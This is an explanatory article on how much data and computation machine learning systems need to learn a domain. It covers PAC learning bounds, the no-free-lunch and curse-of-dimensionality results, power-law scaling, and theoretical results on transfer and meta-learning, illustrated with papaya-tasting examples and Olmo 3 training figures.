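# How much data and computation an AI needs to master a new domain, and how far transfer lowers the cost

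## Samples, computation and prior knowledge

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Most programs that play Go, recognise faces or answer questions in a chat window work this way. Each new skill requires someone to collect examples and pay for computers, which limits how fast an AI system can become capable in many fields. A system that has already learned a lot can often learn the next skill with fewer examples or less computation. Researchers call this effect transfer, and they disagree widely about its size. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part comes from people using "data" and "efficiency" for different quantities.

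### How a learner adjusts to examples

Suppose a program parks a car using a neural network, which is a set of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers, with many adjustable values called parameters. The network takes in a camera picture and outputs a steering angle. Its parameters start out random, so the angles are useless at first. Engineers then collect recordings of people parking. For each picture, a training program measures the error, which is the difference between the network's angle and the one the human driver chose. It works out which direction of change in each parameter would shrink the error, and moves the parameter a tiny step that way. This is backpropagation, the standard method for deep networks, which *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes as "a series of small adjustments". The engineers could also let the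 network steer for itself and score the outcome, with points for stopping between the lines and a penalty for denting the bumper. Learning from such scores is called reinforcement learning.

A sample is one unit of experience that the learner trains on, and the unit depends on the domain. A domain is a family of tasks that share rules and regularities, such as Go, everyday physics or human choice. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts images for vision, words for language and timesteps for games, with the caveat that the totals can be compared directly only within one domain.

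A network can reproduce every recorded angle and still hit the kerb on a street outside the recordings. Researchers therefore care about generalisation, the performance on new cases, and they plot it as a learning curve. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve as

R̄ₙ(A) = E[ R(A(Sₙ)) ]

Here Sₙ is a training set of n samples, A is the learning algorithm, and A(Sₙ) is the trained model. R is that model's average error on new cases. E averages over many random training sets of the same size, because a single set may give a low error by luck. The curve usually falls as n grows, though Viering and Loog review cases where more data makes the error worse. A learner's sample complexity is the number of samples it needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence, and learning theory can put bounds on it.

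Many engineers use "learning curve" differently, to mean the error plotted against the number of training steps on a fixed dataset. Viering and Loog call that a training curve. The difference matters here because a training curve can keep falling without any new examples.

### Three costs

Suppose the parking engineers record 1,000 real attempts and count each as one sample. Each attempt takes a car, a street and a minute or two of a person's time. The engineers then write a simulator, a program that calculates how a car moves when the wheel turns, and have the network make a million attempts in it. They then run the training program over all of these attempts ten times.

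The system used 1,000 real-world samples and a million simulated ones, which caused no tyre wear. Its compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to run the simulator and make all ten passes of adjustment. A newspaper could truthfully report that the system learned to park from a thousand attempts, or that it needed more than a million, depending on whether it counted the simulated ones. Neither figure measures the compute, which would have been larger if the engineers had chosen a bigger network or made twenty passes.

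Lake and colleagues describe a network that trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game, about 924 hours of play, and then trained on each frame roughly eight more times. The repeats added computation but no new experience. They also point out that the hours a computer spends training are not the same as the hours of play it trains on.

Engineers can often reduce the real-world data an AI needs by using more computation, usually to run simulations. How well this works depends on whether anyone can write down the domain's rules. The rules of Go fit on a page, so a simulated game is as good as a real one and a Go program can learn without human games. Nobody has comparable rules for how a colleague will take bad news. In domains like that, engineers can train a world model, which learns to predict what happens next, and use it as the simulator, but they need real recordings to train it.

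Which resource to measure depends on the purpose. Some systems learn more from each real game by replaying it or by playing further games internally. In the comments on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that such tricks help an engineer who has plenty of compute and little data. He considers them somewhat off-topic for comparing machines with people, where he would still want to know the total number of games played. Both purposes are legitimate, so a reader needs to know which one a given figure serves.

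### One model from random numbers to a new task

The language model Olmo 3 is a convenient case to follow because the Allen Institute for AI published its data and intermediate versions along with the finished model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes of the model, the larger with 32 billion parameters.

Those parameters began as random numbers, which is what "training from scratch" means. The first stage was pretraining, which is training on a large, broad body of data before any particular task. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter version was trained to predict each successive token in 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. The right answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label it. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*,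 stress that this matters because the expense of human labelling had limited earlier forms of pretraining. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which puts this stage at around 10²⁴ operations. Pretraining took about six weeks on 512 and then 1,024 specialised processors.

The developers next trained Olmo briefly on a mix of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, a stage they call midtraining, and then on long documents. After that came fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on data from a narrower domain. For Olmo, this meant worked examples with the reasoning written out, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on problems with mostly checkable solutions. One product was a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it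 answers. These later stages took about nine of the 56 days, including repeated trial runs to find good settings. At two dollars per processor-hour, the full 56 days would cost $2.75 million. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence for a newer open model, starting from 7.1 trillion tokens.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, with methods that freeze the model and train only a small addition to it. Both approaches permanently change the system.

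In-context learning does not change the model's parameters. For example, a user who has invented a shorthand can give Olmo three sentences with their translations and ask it to translate a fourth. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) classifies such prompts by the number of demonstrations they contain: none (zero-shot), one (one-shot) or several (few-shot). The model loses whatever it learns this way once the text leaves its input, which in Olmo's case holds at most about 65,000 tokens. In-context learning needs extremely few samples and little compute to read them, but the model must process the examples again each time someone puts them into a new conversation.

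Transfer is how much having learned other tasks changes the data and computation needed to learn a new one. Suppose a hospital wants a model that summarises discharge letters. It could train a network from random parameters or fine-tune a pretrained model such as Olmo, and in each case count the letters needed to reach the same error. Let n(K) be the number of samples a learner needs when it starts with knowledge K, and n(0) the number it needs from scratch. The ratio n(K)/n(0) measures transfer. Both counts are in letters, so the ratio avoids the problem of comparing different units, such as words and game moves. A ratio of 0.01 means that earlier learning reduced the number of samples needed by 99 percent.

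The ratio can also exceed 1. A driver who has reversed a car for years will turn the wheel the wrong way when first backing up with a trailer, because the trailer swings opposite to the steering. In machine learning, this is called negative transfer. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) describes it as a higher error on the new task when the same learning method uses the earlier data than when it ignores them. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, call it a long-standing problem.

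Before anyone relies on a low ratio, they need to check what the model learned in earlier training. Olmo's developers put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare for the later stages, so some of the training for those skills happens before fine-tuning. Similarly, a pretrained model that masters discharge letters from fifty examples may already have been trained on thousands of such letters from the web. Its owner would still save money, but the result would be little evidence of how many examples the model needs for a subject on which the web has no text.

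### The trained model and the algorithm that produced it

The word "AI" covers two things with different properties: the learning algorithm, which turns samples into parameter values, and the trained model, which is the resulting set of values. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC reasoning tests, separates them formally in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He calls the first an "intelligent system" and the second a "skill program", a frozen version of what the system can do at one task at one moment. The survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) draws a similar distinction between a trained model, which simply has a performance, and an algorithm, whose performance depends on the data it receives.

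The Atari system shows that a broad algorithm can produce specialized networks. Its developers used the same algorithm, network design and settings on 49 games, but trained a new network for each one. Each network's vision and tactics fitted the game it was trained on.

A trained model's failure outside its specialty doesn't show that the method behind it is narrow, since the same method might do well in the other domain if someone trained it there. Similarly, one algorithm's success in 49 games doesn't show that it could learn a new game with little data or computation, because the developers started again from random parameters for each game and had to repeat the full training. If an algorithm is general, many domains are within reach, but each may still require a lot of data and computation.

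A pretrained language model can be both a trained model and a learner. Olmo's parameters are frozen when a user types in the private shorthand, so it is a trained model by the definition above, but it also learns something from the three examples. Pretraining has in effect produced a second learner with its own learning curve, which may need far fewer samples than the algorithm that trained it. Anyone who claims that "the AI" needs a certain amount of data has to specify whether they mean the training algorithm or the pretrained model.

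### Efficient at what, and starting from where?

Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, reproduced in the Imperial College course page *Definitions of Machine Learning*, describes a program as learning from experience E with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P. Sample efficiency, or how few samples a learner needs, also depends on all three. For example, parking in an empty bay is a different task from parking on a hill between two vans, and a learner may need a different number of samples for each.

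The target level matters as much, because learning curves can cross. For example, one parking program might fail in 20 percent of attempts after 100 samples and never get below 14 percent. Another might still fail half the time after 100 samples, but reach 20 percent after 2,000 and 1 percent after 50,000. The first program is twenty times as sample-efficient for a 20 percent target, but it never reaches a 1 percent target. Viering and Loog also criticize single-number summaries for hiding such crossings.

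A learner's starting knowledge, or prior, is whatever it assumes before it sees data in the new domain. Engineers build some of it in. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so what it learns about a wheel on the left also applies to a wheel on the right. In the extreme case, an engineer writes the whole parking routine by hand, and the program needs no samples because it learns nothing. Chollet warns that developers can "buy" performance at a given task this way, so his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency accounts for priors, experience and how far the test departs from the training.

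Earlier learning supplies the rest of the prior, and it can completely change how efficient a learner looks. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the same network design can look very inefficient when trained from scratch and very efficient when it adapts from a strong base. The post applies this to people too, describing learner drivers as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Whether this explains the gap between people and machines is disputed, but a comparison that ignores people's earlier learning is at least incomplete.

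### The tenth domain

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel grants for the sake of argument that pretraining may be the machine's counterpart of evolution, but asks why each further skill should still take so much data. The general question is whether an AI system needs about as much data and computation for its tenth domain as for its first, or only a small fraction of that. If the first domain takes 100 units and nothing carries over, ten domains take 1,000. If each later domain takes 2 units, all ten take 118, most of it for the first.

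How far transfer helps may depend on whether one counts samples or compute. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on a few hundred letters can take more arithmetic than training a tiny specialised network on many thousands. It also depends on how one counts the compute used for pretraining. Assigning all of it to the first domain makes that domain's total enormous and the others' look small. Spreading it over every later use, as Patel notes a company can do with its training costs, may add very little to each.

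No single kind of evidence settles how much data and computation a new domain requires, or how much transfer reduces them. Theorems state how many samples are sufficient or necessary under exact assumptions, but it is always uncertain whether a real domain meets those assumptions. Systems trained from scratch, on Go or on video of moving objects, show what a first domain requires with little earlier learning to confuse the count, but they can't show what a second would require. The cleanest evidence on that comes from experiments that train the same network with and without pretraining, usually at sizes small enough for researchers to do both runs. People are a useful benchmark because they show that some physical system can learn a task from a given amount of practice, though nobody fully knows what knowledge and abilities they start with. Records from deployed systems show what companies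 spent on tasks that customers pay for, but companies disclose these figures selectively and rarely train a second system from scratch to measure what transfer saved them.

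## What learning theory proves about a single domain

Learning theorists try to prove, before any training, how many examples a learner will need. Most of their results belong to the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s and by Leslie Valiant in 1984. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain it using the example of a newcomer to an island who tastes some papayas, notes the colour and softness of each, and wants a rule that predicts which of the others will be tasty.

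The learner starts with a list H of candidate rules and picks one that fits every papaya tasted so far. These papayas are a random sample of the ones it will later judge. Even a representative sample can miss rare cases, so the framework allows the chosen rule to err on up to a fraction ε of new papayas, hence "approximately correct". The sample may also be unrepresentative, so the framework allows a probability of up to δ that the rule does worse than that, hence "probably".

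### How many examples a list of rules requires

Suppose one rule on the list is exactly right. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of all papayas. A bad rule judges one random papaya correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it judges m of them correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The learner can only fail if some bad rule fits the whole sample. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them does so is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

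m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Suppose the list contains 2^1000 rules, a number with 302 digits, and ε and δ are both 0.01. Then ln|H| is about 693 and ln(1/δ) about 4.6, so roughly 70,000 examples are enough. Doubling the list adds just 69 examples, because only the logarithm of its size enters the formula. Reducing the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million adds about 920. Accuracy has a much larger effect, since making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number of examples by ten.

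Suppose the newcomer knows enough about fruit to cut the list to 2^50 rules. About 3,900 examples are then enough, 18 times fewer than for the full list. Prior knowledge replaces examples by shortening the list, but the guarantee no longer holds if the newcomer has cut the right rule.

A learner can also keep every rule under consideration but require more evidence for complicated ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David apply this approach to decision trees, which classify by asking a series of yes/no questions. With 20 yes/no facts about each papaya, trees can express every possible rule, and the formula above would require over 70 million examples. But a tree with 15 nodes takes only about 72 bits to write down. For a tree that short, 10,000 examples guarantee, with 99 percent confidence, that its true error is at most about 6 percentage points above its error on the sample. If the true rule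 is simple, a learner that prefers simple rules can find it among a huge number of candidates with a modest number of examples.

Many lists of rules are infinite, such as all the rectangles one could draw on a chart of colour against softness. Theorists then replace ln|H| with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, it is 4. Given any five points, a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest must also contain the fifth, so no rectangle can exclude only that one. With VC dimension d, the number of examples needed is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) closed the last gap between the upper and lower bounds on this number, and *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) treats the case as settled.

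### When no rule on the list is perfect

Two papayas with the same colour and softness may taste different. The learner then can't discard a rule for one mistake. It has to compare error rates, and telling a rule that errs 20 percent of the time from one that errs 21 percent of the time takes many tastings. An average over m examples fluctuates by about 1/√m, so detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. For a finite list, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive

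m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ)

This guarantees an error at most ε above that of the best rule on the list, though even the best rule may be poor. With the same settings as before, the list of 2^1000 rules needs about 14 million examples instead of 70,000, and the list of 2^50 needs about 800,000 instead of 3,900. A better proof can't remove the square in general, because the textbook also gives a matching lower bound.

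A learner can need more examples even when the labels aren't random. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the input fully determines the label, as a detailed medical scan might determine whether an abnormality is present, but the true rule is not on the learner's list. If there is no limit on how many inputs two rules on the list can disagree on, the number of examples needed still grows as 1/ε². If they can disagree on at most K inputs, it grows only as K^(1/3)/ε for a fixed VC dimension and confidence, apart from logarithmic factors, which improves on the earlier bound of K/ε. The improved algorithm memorises some of the labels it has seen, which works because the same input always gets the same label.

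### Limits that apply to every learner

An upper bound gives a number of examples that is enough, and a lower bound gives a number below which every algorithm fails on some task. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) contains a short construction that proves a lower bound. Suppose nearly all papayas belong to one common variety, while 1,000 rare varieties together make up 4 percent. Each rare variety may be tasty or not, independently of the others, which gives 2^1000 possible rules. A learner can only guess about varieties it hasn't tasted, and about half its guesses will be wrong. To get the total error down to 1 percent, it must have tasted at least half of the rare varieties. Only one papaya in 25 is rare, so this takes at least about 12,500 tastings. The simple counting argument gave 70,000, which is within a factor of six of the best possible.

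The no-free-lunch theorem covers the case where the learner rules out no labelling of the inputs. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, for any learning algorithm and any sample size below half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly but on which the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. This is because, if every labelling of the unseen inputs is possible, the observed inputs contain no information about them, so any algorithm gets half of them wrong on average across all labellings.

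So learning always requires a prior. The theorem doesn't rule out a general-purpose learner, though, because almost all of those labellings have no pattern, and nobody needs a machine that can learn them. A useful prior can be very broad. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that a neural network with on the order of T² units can express any rule that a computer can evaluate in T steps, and that the number of samples needed has a bound that depends on the network's size. Assuming only that the right rule is reasonably fast to compute would therefore cover practically every domain of interest. However, finding the right parameters is computationally hard in the worst case.

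### The curse of dimensionality

Another broad assumption is that similar things have similar labels. The nearest-neighbour method relies on it directly, by giving each new papaya the label of the most similar one in memory. Suppose each papaya comes with d measurements scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let c limit how quickly the probability of being tasty can change with distance. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that

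expected error ≤ 2L* + 4c√d · m^(−1/(d+1))

where L* is the lowest error any rule could achieve. Halving the second term takes 2^(d+1) times as many examples. That is 8 times with two measurements and about 2 million times with twenty. The reason is empty space. Boxes with sides of one tenth fill a square in 100 pieces, but a twenty-dimensional cube needs 10^20 of them, and most will never contain an example.

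If an algorithm can assume only that a task is smooth, then however clever it is, the number of examples it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of measurements, d. For every learner there is some smooth, noise-free task on which its error exceeds 1/4 until it has more than (c + 1)^d/2 examples. With c = 2 and d = 20, that is about 1.7 billion examples. A photograph contains millions of measurements, yet networks learn to classify photographs from far fewer examples than this formula gives. Photographs must therefore have much more structure than smoothness, and the networks must be using it.

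### The error that data cannot remove

The term L* is the irreducible error, also called the Bayes error. Suppose 70 percent of the papayas with a certain colour and softness are tasty. The best possible rule calls all of them tasty and is wrong 30 percent of the time. Tasting more papayas would not lower that error, but smelling them might, because the irreducible error depends on what the learner can measure. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a starker example, in which someone has three siblings. No intelligence told only that the first is male and the second is female could work out the sex of the third.

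A learning curve can also level off above this floor. If the candidate rules are too simple, even the best of them makes avoidable mistakes, and more examples won't fix those. An engineer who sees a plateau can't tell from the curve alone whether the domain is noisy or the network is too small.

### Enough data but too little computation

All of these results cover only the number of samples needed, but the work of finding the right rule can be the greater obstacle. In the standard example, parity, a lamp is connected to a panel of 100 switches and is on whenever an odd number of the switches in some hidden subset are up. Each sample is a random setting of the switches together with the state of the lamp.

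If the lamp is reliable, a laptop can find the subset from little more than 100 examples. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) notes that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for such equations, solves the problem efficiently. If the lamp shows the wrong state 10 percent of the time, elimination gives a useless result, because errors accumulate as it adds equations together.

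The data still contain the answer, because the right subset predicts the lamp 90 percent of the time and every wrong one only 50 percent. With 1,000 examples, you can identify the right subset with 99 percent confidence. But checking all 2^100 subsets against those examples takes about 10^33 operations, around a billion times the computation of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage. In general, brute force needs a number of examples proportional to the number of switches n, but time proportional to n·2^n (*Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, 2024).

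Extra data can reduce the computation. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000) gave an algorithm that takes about 2^(n/log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, but needs about as many examples. A later variant by Vadim Lyubashevsky needs only slightly more than n examples and takes longer, but is still faster than brute force. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) describes these two as the state of the art. The evidence that no fast algorithm exists is strong but incomplete, since the unconditional proofs cover only restricted kinds of algorithm, such as those that use only averages of the data.

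How much this matters for AI depends on how closely real domains resemble parity. In parity, someone who has identified all but one of the relevant switches still predicts no better than chance. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), which studies neural networks on a version with few relevant switches, observes that the examples look like random noise until the learner finds the right combination. In most domains, partial knowledge helps, so learning can proceed in steps that each improve performance. A cook who understands salt but not acid, for example, already makes better food. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* concedes that intractable problems don't prove a limit on practical learning. It argues against the idea that a superintelligence could infer gravity from a few frames of a falling apple, because the steps still take time and a system can skip them only by reusing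 knowledge it already has.

### Why the bounds fit neural networks poorly

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a quick estimate of how many examples are enough for models with many parameters. If a computer stores each of p parameters in 64 bits, the set of possible rules is finite, and (128p + 2 ln(2/δ))/ε² examples are enough. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and ε = 0.01, this is about 4 × 10^16 examples, over 7,000 times the 5.5 trillion tokens of its main pretraining stage. The comparison is loose because the formula is for yes/no predictions on independent examples, but adjusting for that difference would not make the estimate a useful forecast.

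Ben-David and colleagues recall that deep networks can fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are replaced with random ones. A bound that depends only on what the network could express is therefore the same for real and random labels, so tightening its constants would not help. Yet a network trained on real labels does well on new cases, while one trained on random labels can't. The difference must come from regularities in the real data and from which of the many fitting rules the training procedure tends to find. As with the short decision trees, the effective list of rules seems to be far smaller than the nominal one, but nobody knows how to write it down.

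### Learning curves that follow power laws

Since the bounds forecast so badly, researchers measure learning curves instead. Over a wide range, the error after n examples often follows a power law:

L(n) = L∞ + A·n^(−α)

L∞ is the error that remains however much data the network gets, and the rest is the reducible error. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. With an exponent α of 0.1, that is 2^10, or about 1,000 times. Halving it again takes another factor of 1,000, so a learner that started with a million examples would need about a trillion. A small exponent also means that large differences in how much data learners need produce only small differences in error. At α = 0.1, if one learner needs a tenth as much data as another to reach any given error, its reducible error is only about 21 percent lower when both get the same amount of data.

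Most explanations of why error follows a power law start from the data. In ordinary text, the k-th most common word appears roughly 1/k times as often as the most common one (Zipf's law). If a domain consists of separate facts, where the k-th most common turns up with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and a learner knows each fact once it has met it, then after n examples it has met most facts up to rank n^(1/(1+a)). The rarer facts account for a share of cases that shrinks as n^(−a/(1+a)), so the error does too. With a = 1/9, error shrinks as n^(−0.1). The learner meets the common facts early, and after that most new examples repeat something it already knows.

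Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, formalizes this intuition for language in a chain of theorems that starts from Zipf's law. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, solves a simple linear model. While there are fewer examples than parameters, the model's error falls as a power of the number of examples, n, with an exponent set by the spread of variation in the data. Once the examples far outnumber the parameters, the error falls as 1/n regardless of that spread.

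Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) consider Dębowski's construction highly stylised. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, they predict the exponent from two measurements on real text. The first, β, describes how quickly the correlation between two words fades as the distance between them grows. With P tokens of training text, sampling noise is about P^(−1/2), so a model can only detect correlations up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). The second, γ, describes how quickly the next word becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Together they give an exponent of γ/(2β), with no other parameters to fit. The prediction was 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written short stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. The exponents measured in networks trained from scratch on each dataset matched these predictions within the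 margins of error. This is impressive, but the test covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and commercial models use contexts thousands of times longer.

Some researchers doubt that the data are responsible for these power laws. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, question whether the solvable linear models represent language modelling. They found power-law curves for networks trained on random walks through graphs, even though the data contained no explicit power law. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that language models share an exponent of about 1/3 whatever text they are trained on. They attribute it to softmax, the function that converts a network's scores into probabilities. As the predictions grow confident, softmax makes each adjustment smaller, and progress slows predictably. In their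 account, the data mostly affect the coefficient A. They cite two fits to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, which gave exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, and suggest that both explanations may be partly right, with the data setting the exponent early in training and softmax setting it later.

| Case | Exponent | Data needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate rule exactly right | 1 | 2 times |
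| Noisy labels | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Language models, according to Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 8 times |
| TinyStories, according to Cagnetta and colleagues | 0.185 | about 42 times |
| Wikipedia articles, according to Cagnetta and colleagues | 0.141 | about 140 times |
| The worked example above | 0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| Nearest neighbour, worst case, 20 measurements | 1/21 | about 2 million times |

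The dispute has practical consequences. If the data determine the exponent, each domain has its own rate of improvement, and better engineering may only shift the curve, though Cagnetta and colleagues leave room for undiscovered methods with larger exponents. If softmax determines it, a design change might speed up learning in many domains at once. Liu and Gore also infer that pretraining runs short of training steps before text, so reusing data could replace collecting more. Neither side has tested its theory on anything like the full range of domains, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that scaling "laws" lack the centuries of precise measurement that support the laws of physics.

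### What the theorems can say about a real system

The theorems show that no system can learn an arbitrary domain without a prior, or predict better than its inputs allow. They can't be used to calculate how many examples a real network needs to learn cookery or contract law, because nobody can specify the list of rules that the network effectively considers. They also don't show that machines always need enormous datasets, because with a good enough prior the required number of examples can be close to zero.

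The assumptions behind PAC bounds also leave out much of what a capable learner would do. Suppose papayas become tasty above some level of softness, and the newcomer wants to locate that level closely enough to misjudge at most 1 percent of the fruit. With randomly chosen papayas, the PAC bound is about 530 tastings. A newcomer who can line the papayas up by softness and choose which to taste can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes only seven. Advice from a local could do even better, though it would count as a single sample. And if the newcomer moves to another island where the papayas are different, the guarantee no longer applies.

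The theory of a single domain treats the list H as given. It shows how many tastings a good list saves, 66,000 in the first example, but not what it took to obtain the list. Theorists have separate bounds, covering several related tasks, for learners that acquire their list in other domains.

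## What learning theory proves about transfer

A learner that faces many related tasks can use the early ones to find a good set of candidate rules for the later ones. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gave the first general theory of how this works. In handwriting recognition, for example, telling A from every other letter is one task and telling B from the rest is another. A step that straightens tilted letters would help with all such tasks.

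Baxter gives the learner a whole family of lists. Tasks arrive at random from what he calls an environment. The learner gets examples of t tasks, looks for one list that contains a good rule for each of them, and uses that list on new tasks from the same environment. In his neural network version, W shared weights turn the input into k features, and each task needs only about k weights of its own to combine them. For a fixed accuracy, and leaving out a constant factor, the number of examples needed per task grows as

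k + W/t

With 10 features and 10,000 shared weights, learning a single task takes about 10,010 examples. Learning a hundred tasks together takes about 110 examples per task, and once the learner has the features, a new task takes about 10. Baxter also cites an experiment in which a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters worked unchanged for learning 2,600 others.

For the guarantee to cover new tasks, the number of earlier tasks must also be on the order of W, which here means thousands. More examples of the same few tasks can't make up for a shortage of tasks, because the learner may have missed whole kinds of task. The guarantee also covers only the average error across tasks. If the best rule on the learned list errs in 1 percent of cases on average, as many as one task in ten may still have an error of 10 percent or more. Someone also has to choose the family of lists,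 a choice Baxter calls the hyper-bias. If the family holds a single list with every possible rule on it, earlier tasks can't give the learner a shorter list. Baxter argues that choosing the family is often much easier than choosing the list itself, because an engineer only has to suppose that useful features exist and supply a network that can express them.

### Who pays for the shared part

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, drop the random environment and require the earlier tasks to be diverse instead. Their learner first fits a shared representation, a function that turns raw input into features, to t earlier tasks with n samples each. It then freezes the representation and fits the rest of a new task to m samples. Up to constants and logarithms, its error on the new task exceeds the best possible by at most

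(1/ν) · √((C_rep + t·C_task)/(n·t)) + √(C_task/m)

C_rep is the complexity of the set of representations the learner considers, and C_task is the complexity of the part specific to one task. In simple models, each is roughly a number of adjustable parameters. ν (nu) is the diversity of the earlier tasks.

The left-hand term is the error from an imperfect representation. It shrinks as the samples per earlier task grow, so a learner with a few large datasets can benefit too, provided they are diverse. The right-hand term is the error from learning the new task itself. A learner that starts from scratch has an error of about √((C_rep + C_task)/m), because it has to learn the representation from the new task's samples alone.

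The theorem assumes that inputs follow the same distribution in every task and that the true representation is among those the learner considers. It also assumes that the learner finds the best fit to its data, which can be computationally intractable.

### A thousand readings and ten flavours

Suppose an instrument takes 1,000 readings from a piece of fruit, and each task is to predict how much one person will enjoy it. Each person's enjoyment is a weighted sum of the same ten flavours, plus noise, and each flavour is a weighted sum of the readings. The flavours span a 10-dimensional subspace of the 1,000-dimensional space of readings.

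| What the learner estimates | Unknown weights | Order of tastings |
|---|---|---|
| The first person's taste, from scratch | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The ten flavours | 10 × 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The twentieth person's taste, given the flavours | 10 | 10 |

*Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) proves that no method can find the subspace from far fewer samples than the middle row gives. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proves that 10 tastings is the right order of magnitude for a new person. Its theorem requires at least twenty earlier people with well over 1,000 tastings each, so it applies only from the twenty-first person on. Requiring higher accuracy raises all three numbers in proportion.

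For ten people, sharing takes 10,100 tastings, slightly more than the 10,000 needed to learn each person separately. For twenty people it cuts the total by about half, and for a thousand by 98 percent. Each person's tastings reveal only one direction in the space of flavours, so the learner needs at least ten people to find all ten, and the saving doesn't start with the second person. Transfer therefore helps less here than it would if learning one domain from a lot of data greatly reduced the data needed for every later one.

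The learner doesn't have to master any of the earlier tasks. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* shows that a few tastings from each of roughly 10,000 people can reveal the flavours, even though they are far too few to predict any one person's tastes. For noise-free yes/no judgements, *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) proves that k + 2 samples per task, here twelve tastings per person, suffice if there are enough tasks.

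If people arrive one at a time, the known guarantee is weaker. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) gives a total of order dk³ + kT tastings for T people, with d readings and k flavours. In this example, that is a million tastings plus ten per person, which would beat separate learning only after about a thousand people. The bound is meant to illustrate a general method, and a specialised analysis might lower it.

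Computation isn't a serious obstacle in this linear model. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning...* (Ding, Du and Fang, 2026) proves that a two-phase version of gradient descent comes within logarithmic factors of the sample limit after a nearly constant number of steps. No comparable result covers deep networks in general.

### When the earlier tasks are too alike

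If everyone so far cares only about sweetness, their tastings can't reveal acidity, however many there are. The diversity ν measures how well the earlier tasks expose such gaps. If a representation that the learner might mistake for the true one does worse than it by some amount on average over the earlier tasks, it may do worse by up to 1/ν times that amount on the hardest new task. With ν = 0.1, a flaw that raises average error by 1 percentage point during pretraining can raise error by 10 points on a new task.

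*The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) analyzes how hard it is to learn a direction that few tasks share. In its example, all tasks but one point the same way, as if 999 people cared only about sweetness and one cared only about acidity. With n tastings from each person and n larger than 1,000, the squared error in the learned subspace is of order d/n. This is about what the learner would get from studying the acidity lover alone, so the other 999 people contribute essentially nothing to finding acidity. If the people outnumber the tastings per person, the guaranteed error grows with each additional sweetness lover.

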